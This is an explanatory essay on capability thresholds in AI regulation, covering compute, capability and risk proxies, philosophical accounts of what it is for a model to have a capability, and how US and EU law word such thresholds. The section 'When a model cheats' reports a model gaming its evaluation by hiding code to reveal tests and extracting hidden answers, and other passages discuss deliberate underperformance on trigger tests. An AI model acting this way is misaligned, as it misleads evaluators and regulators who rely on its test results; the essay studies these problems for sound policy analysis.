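# Capability thresholds in AI regulation and the different ways a model can reach them

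## Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at a stated task or range of tasks. When an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it, a law or company policy imposes duties on the model's developer. For example, a policy might require the developer to guard a model against theft and limit who may use it once the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Thresholds of various kinds are common in regulation. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision, and a children's product may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part.

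With AI, the difficulty in setting a threshold is choosing what to measure. Legislators want to prevent harm, such as deaths or a power grid failure, but nobody can measure in advance the harm a model will cause. They therefore need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm. The two proxies in use are the amount of computation used to train the model and the model's capabilities. A rule could also limit the estimated risk directly.

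### Models, systems and tests

A model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn text or other data into an output. During training, the developer runs examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Most of this happens in pre-training, one long run over an enormous and varied body of data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on examples selected to prepare the model for particular work. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

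Users usually interact with a model as part of a larger system. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the weights and source code as the model and everything else as part of the system, though they note that no common definition exists. Many systems include a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training computation is a total rather than a speed; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. A training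 run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take 100,000 such chips a little over five weeks at constant full speed, which they do not sustain in practice.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test and compare what models can do. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance by wording the instructions well, supplying tools or fine-tuning the model for the task. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence about what a determined user could achieve with the model.

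### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute is, but it is harder to measure, and risk itself is the hardest of the three.

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had one at 10^26. Such thresholds are convenient because developers have to budget for chips, so they can estimate the total before training starts, keep count during the run and report the result afterwards. Outsiders can roughly check the report against the chip-hours a cloud provider bills. The count is less exact than it looks because there is no standard method. Most estimates cover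 only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that this mattered little, since fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and, leaving aside one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew. That view is now dated, and a year later Bommasani and colleagues were already warning that distillation and synthetic data were making the accounting complex.

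A count of arithmetic operations can indicate a model's ability because of scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its developer adds computation, data and parameters together. Ability at specific tasks also rises, but unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate because, for example, what matters about a self-driving car is how often it crashes. In either case, the amount of computation does not show which tasks a model has become good at.

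Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. According to research cited in the same article, improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what had once taken 1.6×10^26. Techniques applied after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Small models can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A compute threshold can also capture harmless models. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that such a threshold may overwhelm evaluators with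 large models that have only benign capabilities.

A capability threshold avoids these problems by using a functional definition, which covers systems based on what they can do, not how they were built. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. However, developers can't test a model's abilities before training it. They can test unfinished versions during training, but later fine-tuning and scaffolding may add abilities, so a reliable answer has to wait until the model is complete. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly follow special rules on training data if it learns that they applied only after the model is already in use.

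The measurement is also inexact, even when it is given as a percentage. Several competing benchmarks measure the same ability, small changes in the wording of a question can move the score, and the questions may have been in the training data. Passing a fair test shows that a model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better elicitation might have succeeded. A developer that knows which test triggers the duties could even train its model to do badly on it. A capability threshold also leaves out factors outside the model. Koessler and colleagues mention the number, skill and willingness of malicious users and how well society has prepared, which no test of the model can measure.

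A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. Other industries already use them. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such figures work because industries such as aviation have long records and failures that engineers understand, both of which AI lacks.

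Anyone may venture an estimate of a model's risk before training, but a well-founded one needs the model's abilities, the terms of its release and some knowledge of how people use it, so it comes last of all. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how the sum would go for misuse. For each way of attacking, expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. One works this out with the AI model in the world and again without it, takes the difference, and adds up the differences over all the ways of attacking. A further factor then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, with free download of the weights usually raising the total and restricted access lowering it. To take made-up numbers: 1,000 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed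 at $5 million each, come to $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm is $225 million, and $125 million of that is due to the model.

The hard part of calculating these risks is estimating the inputs. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculation on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion; losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe the success probabilities and release factors as their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities of harm, but such a threshold is only as reliable as the risk estimate compared with it. Koessler and colleagues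 add that a company facing a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

They conclude that the three kinds of threshold serve different purposes. A compute threshold is a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it may oblige the developer to notify a regulator, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A capability threshold is the main trigger for safety measures: tighter security, restrictions on access, or a halt to release until the safeguards are ready. A developer whose model crosses it may usually go ahead once adequate measures are in place. Risk thresholds, on this view, should for now be used mostly indirectly, to help decide at what level of capability the safety measures should begin.

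The Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' own safety frameworks. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve published policies and found that nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Frameworks often lack the risk limit on which these thresholds should be based. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It scored the framework 20% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the framework did not explicitly connect that definition to its capability thresholds.

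### Five invented systems

Proxies cause problems only when computation, capability and risk do not rise and fall together. The five invented systems below illustrate such cases. All five pass an invented test, which requires a system to complete at least half of a set of simulated network intrusions without human help. (Researchers do use tests of this kind; Anterola and colleagues draw on one that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.) Suppose that a law imposes duties on systems able to carry out such intrusions.

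| System | Training computation (FLOP) | How it comes to pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10^26 | A general model, the product of large-scale training |
| B | 8×10^24 | Distilled from A |
| C | 6×10^24 | Has tools and 200 attempts at each task |
| D | 2×10^23 | A specialist, trained on narrow data |
| E | 2×10^25 | Saw the solutions in training |

Model A is on the scale of real models. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Model D used less than a thousandth of A's computation. It might do badly at history or French and still be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises this possibility for models trained on certain kinds of data.

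If only training compute counts, a threshold of 10^25 covers A and E. It misses B, C and D, which all have the capabilities the law is concerned with, and it includes E, which passes only because it was trained on the answers. Raising the threshold to 10^26 excludes E and leaves only A. Lowering it to 10^23 adds D, but also many other models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 that had already reached that level.

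A capability threshold based only on this test would cover all five systems, including E. A critic could object that E lacks this ability, and that C succeeded as much because of its tools and 200 attempts as because of its model. A risk threshold could cover a different set, because it would depend on who can obtain each system and how much 200 attempts cost.

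## What it means for a model to have a capability

A critic who denies that system E can break into networks, even though it passes the test, must think that having an ability takes more than passing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin tried to say what else it takes. They started from an old theory of human abilities, which says that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried, and adapted it to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Most of their work goes into defining "trying" in a way that doesn't require a machine to have a will. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a guide to describing capability tests, uses the same definition.

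### From one success to reliable success

Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester must choose some vases, which they call queries, and decide what counts as a right answer. The tester must also set the background conditions, such as the lighting, how long Kevin gets with each vase and whether he may pick it up. For a language model that does sums, a query is a pair of numbers, and the background conditions include the wording of the prompt, how the software picks words from the probabilities the model computes, and any scaffold. The line between a model and its scaffold is largely a matter of convention, and Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. The queries must also resemble the tasks the tester cares about. Kevin's success with Yuan dynasty vases would be doubtful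 evidence that he can recognise Ming ones, and a model's success at breaking into undefended simulated networks is doubtful evidence that it can break into defended ones.

The naive test for a capability is to query the model once, under one set of conditions, and conclude that it has the capability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

A single success may be luck, so to have a capability, a model must succeed across a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or fragment of a word) at random. UNIFORM has a minute chance of writing anything a language model can write, including a working attack on a bank, but nobody would say that it can attack banks. How reliably a model must succeed depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin remark that people may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces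 hate speech. The same presumably goes for an intrusion that an attacker can easily attempt many times.

A single failure proves little about whether a model has a capability. People do not lose a skill when the room is too dark to use it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model fresh from pre-training may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A model may also fail questions about spelling because it receives a word like "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw"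 and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that such mistakes are closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

Changing only the prompt can change a model's performance a lot. A few worked examples raise scores on many tasks, and "jailbreak" prompts obtain answers the model otherwise refuses to give. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. The audit cites earlier work by METR in which elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version on certain tasks that require a model to act and not just answer.

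A natural repair is to say that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across the queries under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most people in machine learning use it. It accounts for luck by requiring many successes, and for unfair failures by requiring only one favourable set of conditions.

The orthodox analysis does not account for coincidence. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he may be separating the battered vases from the well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be battered. BERT, an early language model, similarly scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance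 dropped. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs. Both models succeeded reliably on the original questions, so the orthodox analysis would credit them with abilities that the scores do not support.

### The conditional analysis

Under Harding and Sharadin's own definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

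They use "trying" as shorthand for the part about explanation, without attributing any wish or intention to the model. In their view, an explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what would have happened if things had been different. An output is directed at addition if addition predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs better than rival explanations do, such as multiplication or random choice.

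This gives a two-part test in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" It may be adding, but it would give the same answer if the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, and it might if the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows the expected outputs after each change.

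| Prompt | 24 replaces 23 | "plus" replaces "+" | Is the output directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably a new number | Probably a new number | No |

A tester can check the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number should change the output.

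To evaluate a model, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and calculates the success rate among the rest. The model has the ability if that rate is high enough under any one set of conditions. Discarding outputs can change the result. Suppose a model faces 100 simulated intrusions, refuses 40, attempts 60 and succeeds at 45. Its raw score is 45%, below the 50% that this hypothetical test requires, but it succeeded at 75% of the intrusions it attempted. Harding and Sharadin caution that success is weaker evidence of ability when the model attempts fewer queries. If it had attempted only four intrusions and completed three, its success rate would still be 75%, but that would be almost no evidence that it has the ability.

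The two-part test can also mistake a deliberate error for a failed attempt, which matters when a developer would prefer its model to stay below a threshold. Suppose a model adds correctly and then reports the sum plus one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and rewording the question doesn't change its answers. The model meets both conditions of the test, so it appears to be trying to add and failing. The definition itself gives the right result, because "adds and then reports one more" explains the outputs better than "adds badly" does, but a tester has to think of that explanation before checking it. The pattern is easy to spot in sums, but in a failed network intrusion a deliberate error may look just like an unintended one.

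### Limits and objections

Harding and Sharadin offer the two-part test as one way of applying their definition and acknowledge its limits, chiefly that a behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that yield the same outputs under all background conditions. If understanding a language and merely tracking which words occur together always produced the same text, no change to the input would tell them apart, and testers would need evidence from inside the network. This limit matters less to a regulator, because two capabilities that never differ in their outputs do not differ in the harm those outputs do. In practice, however, testers see only a sample of conditions, and two capabilities that match throughout the sample may still produce different outputs in use.

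The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is unclear how much a tester must reword a question to be sure that the model has not memorised it. And because a model's workings are opaque, its behaviour will always allow more than one explanation of what an output was directed at. They conclude that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

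Older objections concern the conditional idea itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states the simple version for people, which is that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. In one counterexample, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have made it if she tried, although she surely has the ability. In another, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one from the bowl if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose, so he seems unable to take one.

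The golfer is not a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success but allows for a miss. The man with the sweets is a harder case, because a model that never complies with a certain kind of request closely resembles him. Developers commonly fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this leaves most harmful capabilities in place and makes the model try less often, because the training changes the network only a little, certain prompts get around it, and a modest amount of further fine-tuning undoes it. But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever make the model try to produce hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability. The definition might still count the ability as present, since the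 model would perhaps succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under it, someone is able to do a thing if there is an action practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which makes the account partly circular. Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer for language models: an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out, and that likelihood can in principle be calculated. The philosopher Romy Jaster's more recent "success view" drops the conditional. On this view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This accounts for the missed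 putt, but someone must still decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

Whether a model that always refuses a task reaches a capability threshold depends on how lasting the refusal is. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, so a rule about "the model", read strictly, might not cover abilities that an afternoon of fine-tuning would bring out. But they also say that if a model needs very little fine-tuning to succeed, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. The amount of computation needed for the fine-tuning could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

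### General and deployment-specific ability

Philosophers would say that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction for models. A deployment-specific ability is what a model can do in the setting where people use it. To assess it, the tester holds fixed whatever users cannot alter and uses only queries and changes that could occur in that setting. For a model behind a web page, the prompt may be the only thing users can alter.

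Suppose a company puts a content filter between its model and the public, and the filter stops every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, but the model still has the general ability to do so, just as a crystal glass stuffed with packing foam is still fragile although it would not break if struck. Philosophers call this masking. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A duty to protect the weights should therefore depend on the model's general ability, while a duty about what the company offers to the public could reasonably depend on what the model can do with the filter in place.

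The philosopher Randolph Clarke disputes that a masked ability is an ability. He argues that if something outside a person's control would stop them whenever they tried to do something, they are in an ordinary sense unable to do it, even if they retain the capacity. This is a serious objection in debates about free will, where the question is what was up to the person. It has less force here because thresholds are meant to monitor capacities that someone else might unlock.

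System E saw the solutions in training, so it is like Kevin, who memorised the labels. If a tester moves the password file in one of the simulated networks, or replaces a piece of software with one that has a different flaw, E will repeat the steps that worked before, and they will fail. Because its outputs do not respond to changes that matter to the task, E has no general ability to break into networks, and the critic is right.

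But Harding and Sharadin also point out that Kevin could earn his living detecting forgeries at an auction house where he has already seen every vase. Similarly, E can break into any network that matches one it memorised. This is harmless if the test used invented networks found nowhere else. But if the testers copied the default set-up of a popular office router, E is dangerous to everyone who never changed the settings, even if it never meets a new case. Memorised answers matter more the more real cases they cover. If they cover every case, there is no longer a difference between memorising the answers and having the capability, so someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly claim to be able to spot forgeries.

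*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that show why a score alone can't establish whether a model has a capability. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of real observations, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which the real observations reflect. But LOOK-UP has only memorised its answers, so it fails when asked about a time that is not in its table.

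### From a definition to a score

The conditional analysis requires reliable success but does not specify how to estimate reliability from a set of answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every score presupposes a theory of what a capability is, and that AI testers usually leave this theory unstated. Reporting average accuracy, for example, assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random noise. They recommend borrowing more explicit models from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities.

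One family of such models gives each question two error rates. The slip probability s is the chance that someone with the necessary skills still gets the question wrong. The guess probability g is the chance that someone without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. Hence

P(correct | has the skills) = 1 − s and P(correct | lacks the skills) = g.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill, and that s is 0.3 and g is 0.05. One correct answer raises the probability that the model has the skill to 93%. One wrong answer lowers it to 24%, which is far from ruling the skill out. Now suppose that the answers may have leaked into the training data, so that a model without the skill would still be right 90% of the time. A correct answer then lowers the probability slightly, from 50% to 44%. Someone who knows how E was trained is in this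 position when E passes the test.

These models were made for people, whose mistakes are fairly random. Jo and Wilson stress that AI models' errors are often systematic. A model may fail a question every time in one phrasing and answer it in another. Since most benchmarks give only one phrasing of each question, repeating the test does not average the error away. Jo and Wilson gave seven open language models differently worded versions of eight tasks and analysed the results under four theories. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because its questions were easier. Estimates of "social reasoning" were markedly higher under a theory that could attribute some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge. The same answers could thus put a model above or below a threshold, depending on a statistical choice that the rule does not specify.

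### When a model cheats

The same difficulty arose on a much larger scale in June 2026, when METR (2026) set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not a measure of how long the model itself can keep running.

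METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

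The time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats such runs. METR usually counts them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

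At first sight, the conditional analysis favours discarding the runs in which the model cheated. When the model digs out the answer file, it is trying to pass the test rather than write the software, so the run is no evidence either way about whether it can write software. But discarding these runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The discarded runs may also not be a random sample. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not do, leaving those runs out overstates its ability.

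Counting cheating as failure suits a company that wants to know how much usable work it would get from a model. According to Transformer, this method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But it probably underestimates what the model could do, because some of the runs in which it cheated might have succeeded without cheating. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous capability should therefore not treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit.

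If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well the model can obtain a pass by any means. Whether that matters depends on the task. Someone making a pathogen cannot succeed by finding an answer file, so a run passed that way gives no evidence either way about the ability a biological threshold covers. A network intruder, however, is not bound by a test's rules, and much of an intruder's work is finding faults in software environments and using them to reach hidden files. The same run that fails as software engineering may therefore count as a success at intrusion. A regulator cannot use any of the three figures without knowing whether each shortcut would also work against a real target. If a shortcut would not, the testers have to close the loophole and run the task again.

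Testers may also be able to change how often the model cheats. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the rate. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, these are background conditions, and the tester should look for a set in which the model attempts the task as intended. The tendency to cheat is a propensity, which is what a model is inclined to do, whereas a capability is what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that more of a capability consistently improves performance, while a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. It also notes that existing tests of propensity often confuse it with capability when the situations differ in difficulty.

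METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It concluded that the model had not, because the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

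## How laws and developers word capability thresholds

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol was "Critical" depended partly on METR's evidence and partly on how OpenAI had defined that level. Lawmakers and developers who write a capability threshold have to decide whether it covers a model or a whole system, which ability counts, how much of it is enough, and what evidence will settle the question. Many also include criteria for how the model was built, such as its size or training method. A threshold with such criteria can miss a model that acquired the dangerous ability in another way.

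### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. Such a model, as defined in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. It might, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target, or help to evade human control through deception.

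The order sets no number or test for "high", "substantially" or "powerful", so whoever applies it must decide what they mean. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model that completes half of a set of simulated intrusions meets the threshold.

The drafters were more careful about hidden abilities. The definition includes a model that "could be easily modified" to perform at the high level. It also includes models whose developers have added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the unsafe capabilities. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the order covered general rather than deployment-specific ability, so a model still meets the definition if it has a content filter or if it refuses requests in a way that a little fine-tuning would undo.

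The same sentence of the order, however, also sets conditions on how a model is built and how widely it applies, and a model must meet all of them. Its developer must have trained it on broad data, it must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", and it must be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also "generally" use self-supervision, a training method in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The word "generally" allows some exceptions, but the parameter minimum has no similar qualifier, so a model with five billion parameters would fall outside the definition regardless of its capabilities. Of the five invented systems, D would fall outside it because its developer trained it on narrow data.

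In practice, the order's capability wording had little effect on which models the reporting duties covered. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for those duties and supplied a temporary test. Under that test, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, this made compute the only test for a general-purpose model. System B, trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, might have met the main definition without falling under the reporting duties. The lower threshold for biological data shows that the drafters gave some weight to what a model learns, since a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. But that threshold would not have covered system D, which was trained on network intrusion with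 2×10^23 FLOP.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's law first defines "general-purpose AI models", then places heavier duties on those it classes as posing "systemic risk".

The first definition, in Article 3(63), covers an AI model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", "including where" its developer trained it by self-supervision on large amounts of data. "Including where" introduces an example of something the definition already covers, so a general model trained by some other method still qualifies. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator, likewise explains that the defining feature of these models is that people can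 deploy them for various purposes. Commentators sometimes treat self-supervised training as part of the definition, which would make it partly a definition by construction, but the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 3* does not support that reading.

The Act's supporting documents do give numbers. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as having "significant generality" if it has at least a billion parameters and went through large-scale self-supervised training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Neither document changes the definition, but a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) will probably look at these figures first, because they are easier to check than "significant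 generality".

The law's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover every dangerous model. System D is exempt because it breaks into networks and does little else, which means it is not general-purpose. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

#### A level that moves

Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold is therefore relative to the best models, and the definition doesn't specify a task or a degree of danger.

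Suppose the best models complete 60% of a set of simulated intrusions this year and 95% next year. A model that stays at 60% matches the best models now but will not next year, even though it can still break into the same networks. Read literally, the definition stops covering a dangerous model because a more dangerous one has appeared. This has some merit, since defenders have a year to prepare for attacks at the old level, and a fixed standard would eventually cover almost every new model, including many that no longer worry anyone. But the definition works only if defences keep up with the best models, and it does not require anyone to check that they do.

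Article 3(64) also does not specify whether a model must match both leaders if one model leads in biology and another in programming. Since only "recorded" capabilities count, an ability that no tester has yet found does not raise the standard.

#### Three ways into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the rule that applies this definition. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities.

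The last provision is an equivalence clause, so the EU uses compute differently from the American order. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that exceeding 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary for classification in the EU, whereas exceeding 10^26 was both sufficient and necessary under the order's temporary test. Systems B and C fall below the European threshold, but the Commission could still designate them if they are general enough to count as general-purpose models.

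The words "or an impact" mean that Article 51 is not purely a capability threshold. A European Commission explainer states that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it significantly affects the internal market for other reasons. A less capable model in very wide use could therefore face the same duties as a highly capable one. This makes sense if the aim is to limit harm to society as a whole.

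The Commission consults the seven criteria in Annex XIII to decide what is equivalent. The first three concern how the model was built: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used in training, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy use. The fourth concerns the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The fifth, which is the closest to capability as the previous section described it, covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it has access to. The last two are the numbers of business users and end-users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

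Annex XIII treats facts about how a model was built as evidence of its capability, so a small model can still qualify through its test results. The American order's parameter threshold made this impossible. However, the annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria, so it is unclear how the Commission should treat a model with few parameters, modest training compute and excellent scores, which is the case where an equivalence clause is most useful.

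#### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated by decision can request a reassessment six months after that decision, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

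The provider of system E could use this right. E's training used 2×10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it is highly capable. The provider could show that E had only memorised the answers to one test. This would not be enough by itself, because E might still match the most capable models in other respects.

The main practical effect of the presumption is to shift the burden of proof. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to argue that it doesn't belong in the category, while a model below that figure stays out unless someone shows that it belongs. The provider knows the most about the model but has little reason to volunteer that evidence. B and C may therefore be left out, even though the text allows the Commission to include them.

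Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which incorporates that summer's amendments to other parts of the Act.

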